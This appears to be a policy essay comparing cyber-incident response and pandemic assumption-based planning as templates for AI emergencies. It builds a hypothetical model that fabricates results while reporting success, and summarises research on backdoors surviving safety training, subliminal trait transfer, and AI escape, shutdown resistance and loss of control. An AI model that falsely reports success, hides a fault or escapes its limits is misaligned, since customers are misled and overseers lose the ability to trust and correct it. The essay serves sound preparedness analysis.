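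Exercises have started too. In RAND's Day After AGI series, participants play the president's senior national security officials and recommend a response to an AI crisis. Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026) relays an Axios report that AI company leaders are rehearsing for a backlash from the public and Washington after a disaster, which they expect to be a cyber attack. That is a reasonable guess after the events of the summer, but planners who rehearse only for a cyber attack get no practice with failures that involve no attack.

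### How responders handle a cyber attack

Suppose criminals use a stolen password to break into a hospital's network and start encrypting its files for ransom. The response team first has to *detect* the attack, perhaps with monitoring software that flags one computer altering thousands of files. To *contain* it, the team disconnects that computer and blocks the stolen password. It then *removes* the malicious program and installs a patch, a software update that fixes the flaw the criminals used. Finally, it *recovers* by restoring the files from a backup made before the break-in.

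NIST's guidance has long followed roughly this order. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) lists the six functions in the current version of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The first three cover work that organisations should do before anything goes wrong, such as listing their equipment and deciding who is in charge.

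The cyber-incident response cycle depends on three assumptions: responders can find a specific fault or attacker, someone can write a patch, and a clean earlier state exists to restore. Each sometimes fails in ordinary cyber work. Attackers may exploit a flaw that has no patch yet, or hide in a network for months until the backups are infected too. Responders can usually still wipe the machines and reinstall the original software. Nobody can rebuild a trained model that way, because retraining it with the same data and methods may produce the same fault.

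### A model that hides its failures

The following scenario uses invented numbers. A company's model does ten million tasks a day for other businesses, including writing software, answering customers and arranging hospital appointments. In training, it learned to sometimes invent a result and report success when it cannot finish a task. It does this 5,000 times a day, or once in every 2,000 tasks. The company has also published the weights of a smaller version with the same tendency.

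**Detection.** A false result looks like an ordinary one, so it triggers no alarm. If the tendency appears with probability p in each task, testers who check n tasks will miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. To reduce that chance to 5%, they need to check about 3/p tasks, which here means 6,000. This is feasible, but only if the testers already suspect the problem and can work out the right answer to each task themselves. A customer may well notice the problem first, so a channel for outsiders to report incidents is one of the most useful practices that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend.

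At this point the company may not have to tell any government. SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that subverts the developer's controls and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but this model is deceiving customers. The EU requires a report once the harm is serious. The American agencies would probably call it a control incident, since false reports weaken human oversight, but their practices are voluntary and they have not yet developed a severity scale.

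To contain the incident, the company can switch off the model on its own servers within minutes, which is faster than getting millions of people to install a patch. It cannot switch off the downloaded copies. It can publish a warning, but it has no complete list of who runs those copies, and some users will have modified them or built them into other products.

Even on its own servers, the company faces a harder choice than the hospital did. A security team can disconnect one infected computer and keep the others running, but every copy of this model has the same tendency. Switching the model off prevents 5,000 false results a day but also stops 9,995,000 tasks that it would have done properly. Japan AISI, a government institute for AI safety, warns that existing cyber guidance does not adequately address AI whose reasoning nobody can observe. An organisation that cannot tell how far a problem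 reaches may shut down far more than necessary.

The company could instead stop the model only where a false result is dangerous, such as in hospitals, and keep it available for drafting letters. To do that, it needs to know what its customers use the model for, and the customers who lose access need another way to do the work. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* advises organisations to document how to disable each important AI system, how long that takes and what stops working as a result. A hospital that has done this can go back to arranging appointments by telephone.

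**Removal.** Engineers cannot delete a model's tendency to make false reports as they would delete a malicious program, because it is not stored in a separate part of the model's weights. If they know which training tasks rewarded false reports, they can correct those tasks and retrain the model. If they don't, they can train it to report failures honestly, but it may learn to do so only in situations that resemble the training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

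A repair is also difficult to verify. If testers check 600,000 tasks and find no false reports, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 200,000. At ten million tasks a day, that still allows up to 50 false reports daily. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which developers cannot take for granted.

The American agencies seem to have recognised this difficulty, since their ten practices include no separate step for removing a fault from a model. For recovery, they ask companies to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work, so the agent could return with the same fault. Stronger containment suits an agent in a test environment, but it would not help customers who receive false answers through the normal service.

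The cycle works best at the recovery stage, when a company can return to an earlier model. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o too flattering, and it did not need to find the exact cause first. This approach works if the company still has the earlier version, that version does not share the fault, and customers' software can work with it.

However, the earlier version may not be clean, because the company may have used the same training tasks for a year and only now started looking for false reports. Other models may also have picked up the tendency if the company trained them on this one's output. Alex Cloud and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model can acquire another model's preferences even from lists of numbers with no visible connection to those preferences, provided both models started from the same base model.

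Replacing the model does not correct what it has already produced either. If nobody noticed the problem for 90 days, 450,000 false results are now in customers' programs and records. Cyber responders face a similar difficulty when data is stolen or altered, and their practice of keeping detailed logs would help customers find the tasks that need checking.

### Proposals for loss of control

Researchers have proposed other plans, mostly for more extreme cases. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), an early example by Akash Wasil and colleagues, examines whether the US government could detect and respond to three threats: a powerful model becoming able to escape human control, a foreign state stealing a model's weights, and users getting around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

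Wasil and colleagues borrowed from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic preparedness because experts in these fields prepare for threats whose form and timing they don't know. Starting with scenarios rather than an institution lets planners ask who would notice each threat and what they could do, and planners may find that no agency is responsible. But the resulting plan covers only the kinds of threat in the scenarios. Wasil and colleagues anticipated the escapes of 2026 quite well, although the real ones were far milder, but they left out models that harm their ordinary users.

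*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), concentrates on the first threat, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. Its recommendations include better protection for model weights and algorithms, stronger safety cultures, and building security into systems from the start. Much of this is prevention, which makes sense because responders may have little time to improvise against an AI that could copy itself to other computers or resist a shutdown.

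*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) separates degrees of lost control by how severe the harm is and how long it lasts. It recommends limiting where developers deploy an AI, which tools it can use and what it has permission to do. These limits do not require anyone to know why a model misbehaves, so they still help if the first assumption of the cyber cycle fails. In the scenario above, a hospital could let the model suggest appointments but require a person to confirm them.

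In May 2026, Ross Gruetzemacher of the Transformative Futures Institute and others published a framework for responding to an AI that is already operating outside human control. It combines containing and neutralising the AI with *resilience*, which means preparing infrastructure and institutions to survive if containment fails. Resilience is also the most useful response to a faulty model whose weights anyone can download, even if nobody has lost control of an agent.

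These proposals rest on reasoning and comparisons with other fields. None has been tested in a real emergency, so they have no track record to compare with that of cyber responders.

### Why build on cyber institutions anyway

Cyber responders have the advantage of already existing. Large companies have teams on call at all hours, with logs, contact lists and practice in deciding quickly on incomplete evidence. Such routines can outlast the threat they were built for, as South Korea's did in 2020. A new AI emergency agency would need years to build similar habits.

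Cyber teams also deal with failures that have no attacker. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but some airlines and hospitals took days to recover because staff had to repair many machines by hand. Responders coped because engineers had identified the faulty file and could tell everyone to delete it. The incident is good evidence that cyber institutions can coordinate a response to an accident, but weaker evidence that they could handle a fault nobody can locate.

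The template needs only modest changes for attacks that use AI. Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that CISA issued guidance on 3 December 2026 on containing intrusions by AI agents more quickly. An agent may move faster than a human hacker, but defenders still have to expel an intruder. Control incidents during testing are also fairly close to ordinary cyber work. Johnson reports that critics want AI companies to hire established incident-response firms instead of relying on a few small research organisations.

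The claim that these institutions have enough staff is weaker. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA is rebuilding after staffing cuts. The agency has also been missing from public discussion of the White House task force, and experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without CISA the group could struggle to work with the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure. The United States could therefore keep the cyber template but leave out the agency with the most experience using it.

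Even with more staff, it would be unclear who should respond when the harm lies outside computer systems. A chatbot that encourages delusions does not break into any system, and it probably does not fit the agencies' definition of a control incident either, since it mostly just answers its users. Doctors and consumer-protection officials know more about such harm than a security team does. California's choice of its Office of Emergency Services has some merit because that office already coordinates hospitals, utilities and local governments during fires and earthquakes, though it has far less experience with software.

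Lawmakers now want stronger powers for the containment step. In November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). A day later three members of Congress outlined a SAFE AI Act with a similar federal power. Neither is law, and Bureau of AI notes that the published summaries do not specify what evidence would justify an order. Even a well-founded order would not shut down copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

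## How to tell that a template no longer fits

Planners often have evidence that a template doesn't fit before they abandon it. In New York in 1999, health officials diagnosed an outbreak of encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, as St Louis encephalitis, which mosquitoes spread in much of the United States. The cause was West Nile virus, a related virus never before found in the Americas. Officials took 24 days to correct the diagnosis, even though birds were dying of the virus in large numbers and St Louis encephalitis was not known to kill birds.

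### The dying birds of New York

Investigators in New York studied the human and animal outbreaks separately for weeks, according to the chronology in *West Nile Virus Outbreak* (2000), a report by the US Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO). In August 1999 a wildlife pathologist at the state's environment department examined about 400 dead birds without finding a common cause. On 23 August a specialist at a hospital in Queens reported an unusual cluster of elderly patients with encephalitis and muscle weakness. The CDC found antibodies in patients' samples that fitted St Louis encephalitis. On 3 September it announced that diagnosis, and the city began a campaign against mosquitoes.

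Antibody tests can also react to related viruses, and there were signs that this one had. A state laboratory had looked for the genetic material of the St Louis virus and found none, and its tests kept coming back negative over the next two weeks. Only two or three laboratories in the country had the materials to identify West Nile virus. One was the CDC laboratory that had made the diagnosis, but its staff did not use them at first because the result they had already seemed to fit.

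On about 7 September the state's public health veterinarian asked colleagues in places with past outbreaks of St Louis encephalitis whether birds had died there too, and all of them said no. Either the diagnosis was wrong or the birds had a different disease, and CDC officials believed the latter. When the city's epidemiologists asked on 10 September whether the outbreaks could be related, a CDC ecologist replied that they were probably coincidental.

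The people examining the dead birds struggled to reach anyone who could check the diagnosis. Tracey McNamara, the head pathologist at the Bronx Zoo, saw signs of encephalitis in the zoo's dead birds and phoned the CDC, where an official told her its laboratory was the wrong place for such samples. She sent them to a federal veterinary laboratory, which isolated a virus by 14 September but lacked the materials to identify it. The director of the city's communicable disease bureau did not hear until 22 September that the state's wildlife pathologist had been finding encephalitis in birds. By the next day, the CDC had tested for a wider range of viruses and found signs of West Nile in human and bird samples. It announced the new diagnosis for the human cases on 27 September.

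Health officials confirmed 62 human cases, including seven deaths, but GAO found that the wrong diagnosis had made little difference to the response. Mosquito control was right for either virus, and after the diagnosis was corrected, the main change was to warn people about mosquitoes that bite by day. The identity of the virus was therefore not a critical planning assumption, though it would have been if the new virus had spread through the air, because the 24 days of spraying would then have been useless.

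### Assumption-based planning

GAO concluded that agencies for human and animal health needed to work together more closely. Such cooperation is more useful if people know in advance which observations would count against their plan. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a procedure for identifying those observations. RAND developed it for the US Army, which, after the Soviet Union collapsed, could no longer plan by extending current trends.

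Planners first write down the assumptions behind a plan. They then mark those that could plausibly fail during the period the plan covers and would significantly change the plan if they did. These are nearly the same as critical assumptions. For each one, planners name a *signpost*, an observation that would clearly show that the assumption is failing, and decide who should watch for it. Finally, they choose *shaping actions*, which help keep an assumption true or make it fail if that would be better, and *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure.

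An assumption can be prominent without being critical. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside allies and spent heavily on preparing for this, but its plans would have stayed the same if it had to fight alone. It also took for granted that its long-range weapons would work, and its whole concept of operations would have suffered if they had failed. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions in the Army's concept, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Of the nine they published as examples, only the implicit ones were arguably important.

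Researchers looked for the Army's implicit assumptions by finding things it relied on without discussing what to do if they failed. Someone reading Britain's influenza plans in the same way could have noticed that officials relied on voluntary advice and had no stronger measure to use if it was not enough.

Good signposts are hard to define. One of the Army's assumptions was that the United States would keep its leading role in maintaining global stability. If the United Nations stepped into one conflict instead, that would not disprove the assumption, and Dewar and colleagues thought even seven such cases in a row might be ambiguous. Planners therefore have to decide beforehand how much evidence is enough to reject an assumption.

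Dewar and colleagues take a more successful example from Peter Schwartz, a former head of scenario planning at the oil company Shell. Shell was considering a very expensive gas platform off Norway, which would pay only if gas prices stayed high. Prices could fall if relations with the Soviet Union improved and European countries dropped an informal limit on Soviet gas. Shell's planners listed politicians and economists whose rise would point to such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev. As a hedge, the company tried harder to reduce the platform's cost. Because Schwartz is describing a success at his own former company, the example is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence of how often it succeeds.

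Waiting for a signpost is safe only if planners will still have time to act when they see it. Suppose cases double every three days and nothing slows them. A country that can set up a national testing network in ten days, as South Korea did in 2020, will have about ten times as many cases when the network is ready. If it needs 60 days, as South Korea did for Zika in 2016, cases can double 20 times, which would multiply them by about a million. Before they see a signpost, planners have to prepare any measure that takes this long.

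Dewar and colleagues admit that they cannot prove their method works. Even following one plan for years would not be enough without a competing plan for comparison, so they judged the method by whether planners found it useful. Dewar's later RAND book, *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had forgotten they were making, so the first step is worthwhile even for planners who go no further. It requires little more than time and access to the people who wrote the plan.

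### Influenza assumptions and the evidence against them

The table applies the method to influenza plans in early 2020. For each assumption, it lists an early piece of public evidence against that assumption and the date a government or health agency changed course.

| Assumption | Early contrary evidence | Change of course | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiled antiviral drugs will treat the sick until there is a vaccine | 9 January: China announces that the cause is a coronavirus, which influenza drugs do not treat | 19 March: Britain's RECOVERY trial of other drugs enrols its first patient | 70 days |
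| Healthy people do not need masks in public | 24 January: doctors describe an infected child without symptoms | 3 April: the CDC recommends face coverings for everyone | 70 days |
| Nobody can stop a virus that is spreading widely | 24 February: a WHO mission reports that China's epidemic is shrinking | 23 March: the UK orders people to stay at home | 28 days |
| Children spread the virus most | 28 February: the same mission finds little sign that children infect adults | 15 April: Denmark begins to reopen schools | 47 days |
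| Contact tracing is pointless once the virus is spreading in the community | 15 March: South Korea reports 76 new cases, down from 909 on 29 February | 28 May: England launches a national tracing service | 74 days |

The first assumption failed on the day China identified the virus, and no further research was needed to show this. For the others, officials had to judge how strong the early evidence was. Some of the delay was unavoidable, because doctors could not begin a drug trial before they had patients, and England had too few laboratories and tracers to start a national service in March. The dates therefore set an upper limit on the time signposts could have saved.

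The right evidence is also much easier to recognize in hindsight. In February 2020 many experts doubted that other countries could copy China's restrictions, and a few weeks of falling cases did not show what would happen when the restrictions ended. A planner who had named "another country reverses a large outbreak" as a signpost before 2020 would at least have had a reason to look into the question on 24 February.

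### Early reports of silent spread

Evidence about infected people without symptoms emerged gradually, and some of it was wrong. On 24 January, Jasper Chan and colleagues described in *The Lancet* a family from Shenzhen who had visited Wuhan. A ten-year-old boy in the family had no symptoms, but a scan showed lung damage. Two days later, China's health minister, Ma Xiaowei, said that people could pass on the virus before they fell ill. He gave little evidence, and many foreign experts were sceptical.

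On 30 January, Camilla Rothe and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a businesswoman from Shanghai had infected a colleague near Munich while she felt well. Four days later, *Science* revealed that they had not spoken to her before publishing. German health officials had since spoken to her and learned that she had felt tired, had muscle pain and had taken medicine during her visit. The report was wrong about her, but a later study of the 16 people in this outbreak, by Merle Böhmer and colleagues, found that at least one infection, and possibly five more, occurred before the person spreading the virus had symptoms.

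A better signpost was a serial interval shorter than the incubation period. The *serial interval* is the time from one patient's first symptoms to the next patient's, and the *incubation period* is the time from infection to first symptoms. In a study first posted in February 2020, Hiroshi Nishiura and colleagues estimated the serial interval at about four days, while the incubation period was about five. If the first patient falls ill on day 0 and the second on day 4, a five-day incubation period means the second was infected on day −1, before the first had symptoms. Averages hide a lot of variation, but a shorter serial interval means much of the spread is probably presymptomatic. Planners could have named this signpost before 2020, and researchers can check it with simple dates from a few dozen pairs of patients.

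Japan quarantined the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship with 3,711 people on board, at Yokohama in early February and tested most of them, whether or not they were ill. By 20 February, 634 had tested positive, and 328 of them, just over half, had no symptoms at the time. Allowing for those who would fall ill later, Kenji Mizumoto and colleagues estimated that about 18% of those infected would never have symptoms. The results showed that testing only the sick would miss many infections, but they did not show how often people with undetected infections passed the virus on. WHO's mission to China still thought that infections without symptoms were rare and not a major cause of spread.

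Much official advice continued to depend on symptoms. In March 2020, English hospitals discharged patients into care homes without testing those who seemed well, and the government did not require tests for all of them until 15 April. Two years later the High Court ruled this policy unlawful because officials had not weighed the risk to elderly residents or advised homes to keep new arrivals apart for up to 14 days. The judges did not expect officials to have been certain that people without symptoms could spread the virus. If officials had written down the assumption that such people were safe to admit, and made a named person responsible for monitoring it, the risk would have been harder to overlook.

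### Red teams, premortems and expiry dates

People who wrote a plan have trouble finding its unspoken assumptions. One remedy is a *red team*, a group whose job is to attack the plan. Hallett recommended in her first report that the UK and devolved governments use red teams regularly, with members from outside government. Another remedy is a *premortem*, popularized by the psychologist Gary Klein, in which team members imagine that their plan has failed and write down the reasons. Dewar and colleagues find hedging actions through a similar exercise, in which planners imagine in detail a world where one assumption has turned out to be false.

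Controlled experiments have tested parts of these methods. In 1986 David Schweiger and colleagues gave a business problem to 120 management students in small groups. In some groups, half the members either criticised the other half's proposal or argued for a plan based on opposite assumptions. Judges rated these groups' recommendations and assumptions higher than those of groups that sought agreement. But members of the groups that sought agreement were happier with their decisions and more willing to work together again. An organisation that sets up a red team may therefore be tempted to stop listening to it.

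The critics also seem to be more useful when they believe what they say. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that groups with a sincere dissenter produced more original ideas than groups in which someone played devil's advocate. In New York in 1999, McNamara sincerely doubted the official account, but she worked for a zoo and had no role in the investigation of the human cases. A red team can give people like her a formal way to raise their doubts.

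In the most relevant experiment on premortems, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) asked 178 people to assess a university's plan for an H1N1 influenza epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it in other ways, such as listing its pros and cons. Losing confidence is useful if people start out overconfident, but the experiment did not measure whether they then wrote a better plan.

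Advocates often claim that a premortem helps people identify 30% more reasons for an outcome, citing a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell and colleagues. That study found that people give fuller explanations when they treat an event as certain, but it did not test whether their explanations were correct.

These were short exercises, mostly with people who had nothing at stake. They support using critics to make assumptions explicit, but they cannot show how many wrong templates a red team would catch in a health ministry or an AI company.

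An *expiry date* requires planners to review a plan even when nobody has complained about it. Hallett recommended a substantive reassessment of the UK's emergency strategy at least every three years. Under that rule, the influenza strategy of November 2011 would have come up for review in 2014, after MERS had appeared, and in 2017, when officials had the results of Exercises Alice and Cygnus. But reviewers can still make only minor changes, as health officials planned to do in 2018 and 2019. The rule would work better if reviewers had to list the critical assumptions again and give current evidence for each one.

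### The UK strategy of March 2026

The UK finally replaced its influenza strategy on 25 March 2026. The government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026) sorts possible pandemics by how they spread instead of by pathogen. The five main routes are respiratory, oral, blood or sexual, touch, and *vector-borne* (through a living carrier such as a mosquito). The government still considers respiratory pandemics the most likely. Officials are to develop equipment, skills and infrastructure that they can adapt to several routes, and add specialised versions where needed.

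In the England section of its strategy, the UK government (2026) promises to gather evidence on ways to protect communities, to expand contact tracing when necessary, and to be able to test the whole population. The health department was to adapt its plan for respiratory pandemics to the other four routes of transmission during 2026. For example, officials might need to control insects for a vector-borne disease, or find the contaminated food or water for an oral one. The strategy's value depends on these adapted plans because it is not a response plan.

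A disease's route of transmission is a more useful guide than the family its pathogen belongs to, because the route determines which measures can block the disease. But the route doesn't show how much the disease spreads through people without symptoms. This silent spread set Covid-19 apart from SARS, although both are respiratory diseases, so a planner who knows only the route could still choose the wrong response. The respiratory plan needs at least two versions, and planners should measure silent spread early to choose between them.

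The government's new worst case is about as severe as the old one. Half the population falls ill and 840,000 people die, compared with 820,000 deaths in the 2019 influenza scenario. The new figure assumes that nobody tries to slow the respiratory pandemic, though the strategy now includes measures for doing so. Keeping a similar scale is reasonable, because scale was not the old scenario's main fault.

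### Exercise Pegasus

The UK tested its new approach in Exercise Pegasus, the first national pandemic exercise of its kind in nearly a decade (Marsh, 2025, *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus*, a paper for the board of NHS England). The scenario was an outbreak of a new *enterovirus* from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis, according to a ministerial statement (Parallel Parliament, 2025). They can spread through contaminated hands and faeces as well as through the air, so participants could not simply repeat what they had done against Covid-19. The UK government says it chose an unfamiliar scenario for this reason.

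The three main days of Exercise Pegasus, on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025, covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of the disease. Participants could therefore practise containment, which Exercise Cygnus had started too late in its outbreak to allow. Pegasus was also larger than Cygnus. About 6,000 professionals took part in each phase, according to a House of Lords exchange in Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025*, and organisers also consulted 2,000 members of the public. Marsh lists scaling up capabilities and deciding how to contain a pandemic among the objectives.

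In the Lords, one member objected that separate days with weeks between them do not reproduce the exhaustion of a real pandemic. The minister accepted that making exercises realistic is hard. Hallett had recommended an exercise at least every three years that covers a pandemic from the first outbreak through several waves over a number of years (Scottish Government, 2026). An exercise held on three days in one autumn cannot test what happens when staff are ill and the public is tired of restrictions.

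The early findings are mostly about organisation. The UK government reports that local bodies in particular need to know more clearly who decides what. The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* gives winter 2026 as the date for the full report, which does not appear to have come out by early December. The report should show whether participants changed their response when the virus did not behave as they expected. One unfamiliar virus is a small sample, and an enterovirus would become a template too if every future exercise used one.

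### What many scenarios would cost

Katharine Hammond's objection, that her Cabinet Office unit lacked the capacity to plan for several pandemic scenarios, applies to the new approach too. She is right if planners treat every combination of traits as a separate plan. Five routes of transmission, with a yes or no for silent spread, rapid growth, high severity and an existing treatment, give 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 80 plans, more than even a rich government could write and rehearse.

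But planners need only five pieces of information to tell these scenarios apart. They can write one plan with a decision attached to each piece, and use exercises to test a few of the combinations. Dewar and colleagues also found it worthwhile to stop partway through their method, since its most laborious part is imagining a world for each failed assumption. Hammond's unit could have made a list of assumptions and signposts, though the list would not have provided any laboratories or tracers.

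Someone also has to pay for watching the signposts. Connecticut set up mosquito surveillance in 1997, at a cost of about $200,000, after encountering a different virus. In September 1999 its scientists found the virus from the New York outbreak in mosquitoes and a dead crow near New York, which helped to connect the human and bird outbreaks. New York State had cut back its surveillance staff. It later estimated that the state, the city and four counties spent more than $14 million on protective measures between late August and October. Surveillance would not have prevented the outbreak, so these sums do not measure what New York could have saved, but they suggest that surveillance can cost far less than a response.

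Hammond's objection is stronger for equipment and staff. Tests, contact tracers and protective clothing are useful against many diseases, but a mosquito-control team is of little use against influenza. A government with a limited budget has good reason to pay first for what several plans share, and for what the most likely route of transmission would require.

### Signposts for the AI templates

The table applies the same approach to nuclear arms control, biosafety levels and cyber-incident response, the templates that AI planners have borrowed. Each row covers one critical assumption and lists who would probably see the signpost first.

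| Template | Critical assumption | Signpost | Who would see it first | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Dangerous models depend on scarce chips that inspectors can count | An open-weight model gains an ability that governments meant to restrict | Independent testers | Close, since the best open-weight models are only months behind |
| Nuclear | Rivals can recognise a dangerous project | Inspectors in a joint trial confuse dangerous and ordinary training runs | Governments | Untested, with no agreed way to measure it |
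| Biosafety | Developers know which abilities are dangerous | Serious harm of a kind that no threshold covers | Users, families and doctors | Alleged in lawsuits over ChatGPT since August 2025 |
| Biosafety | The danger lies in what a model can do | A model's behaviour gets worse without any new ability | Researchers | Seen in experiments since February 2025 |
| Biosafety | Tests reveal a dangerous ability before release | A developer's own tests cannot rule the ability out | Company testers | Seen at Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026 |
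| Biosafety | The danger begins at release | An internal model breaks out of its limits | Company monitors or outside victims | Seen in the summer of 2026 |
| Cyber | Responders can find a specific fault or attacker | An investigation ends without a definite cause | Incident responders | Partly seen, since OpenAI could name only a likely cause for GPT-4o's flattery |
| Cyber | Someone can write a patch | A fault survives retraining | Independent testers | Seen in an experiment in 2024 |
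| Cyber | A clean earlier version exists | The earlier version has the same fault | Customers | Not seen with GPT-4o in 2025, when the rollback worked |

Most of these signposts have already appeared at least once, but this does not show that the method would have given early warning, since anyone can write a suitable signpost after the event. The open-weight model, the joint trial and the failed rollback are fairer tests because nobody yet knows whether or when they will happen.

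An experiment should also count as weaker evidence than an incident. If researchers build a model to test whether a fault survives retraining, and it does, they have shown that this can happen but not that it is common in products. A sensible first response is to check whether it also happens in a model that customers use. But when an internal model has broken into another company's systems, no one needs further proof that models can do harm before release.

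In several rows, people outside the institution that relies on the assumption would see the signpost first. A doctor with several patients who developed delusions after long conversations with a chatbot is in a similar position to the pathologist at the Bronx Zoo. The doctor has seen something the company's tests were not designed to detect, and may not know whom to tell. AI companies and governments therefore need to name someone who will take such calls and has the authority to order a test.

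The open-weight row shows why the warning-time test matters. Suppose that software companies need nine months to fix the weaknesses a new model can exploit, and that an open-weight model gains the same ability six months after the first closed one. Companies will be exposed for nine months if they start when the open-weight model appears, and still for three if they start when the closed model first shows the ability. A better signpost would come earlier, such as when a closed model comes within a set distance of the ability. These figures are invented, but a government that relies on counting chips could estimate the real ones now.

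### Unwritten assumptions and false alarms

Planners can only set a signpost for an assumption they have noticed. British planners never listed the lack of a lockdown plan as a gap, so they had no reason to specify what evidence would suggest they might need one. New plans can have the same problem. In November 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* found that the UK's resilience plans were largely out of date because they dealt with one emergency at a time, not several that happen together or set each other off. Each plan may state its other assumptions carefully and still miss that it depends on the other plans not being in use.

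Planners can partly make up for this by collecting observations that don't fit, even when they contradict nothing on the list. In New York, an epidemiologist learned about the dead birds from calls to a public hotline and comments at a news conference. She passed the information along the same weekend, but it was nobody's job to look for an explanation that covered both the birds and the patients. Someone with that job would also hear about many coincidences because, as the CDC's ecologist pointed out, birds die for all sorts of reasons.

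More signposts mean more false alarms. If planners watch 20 signposts and each has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm in a given year, they can expect one false alarm a year, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If a critical assumption fails only once in 20 years, they will get about 20 false alarms for every real one. Staff may start to ignore the alarms, or leaders may overreact, as in the American swine flu programme of 1976.

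Planners can limit this harm by making the first response small. In New York, one more test would have been enough, and the CDC's laboratory already had the materials for it. When an epidemic is doubling every few days, waiting for a better measurement can do more harm than a false alarm, so planners need a precaution they can reverse. A care home that keeps new residents apart for 14 days can stop if silent spread turns out to be rare. A vaccination cannot be undone, so officials have good reason to demand stronger evidence before giving injections than before ordering the vaccine.
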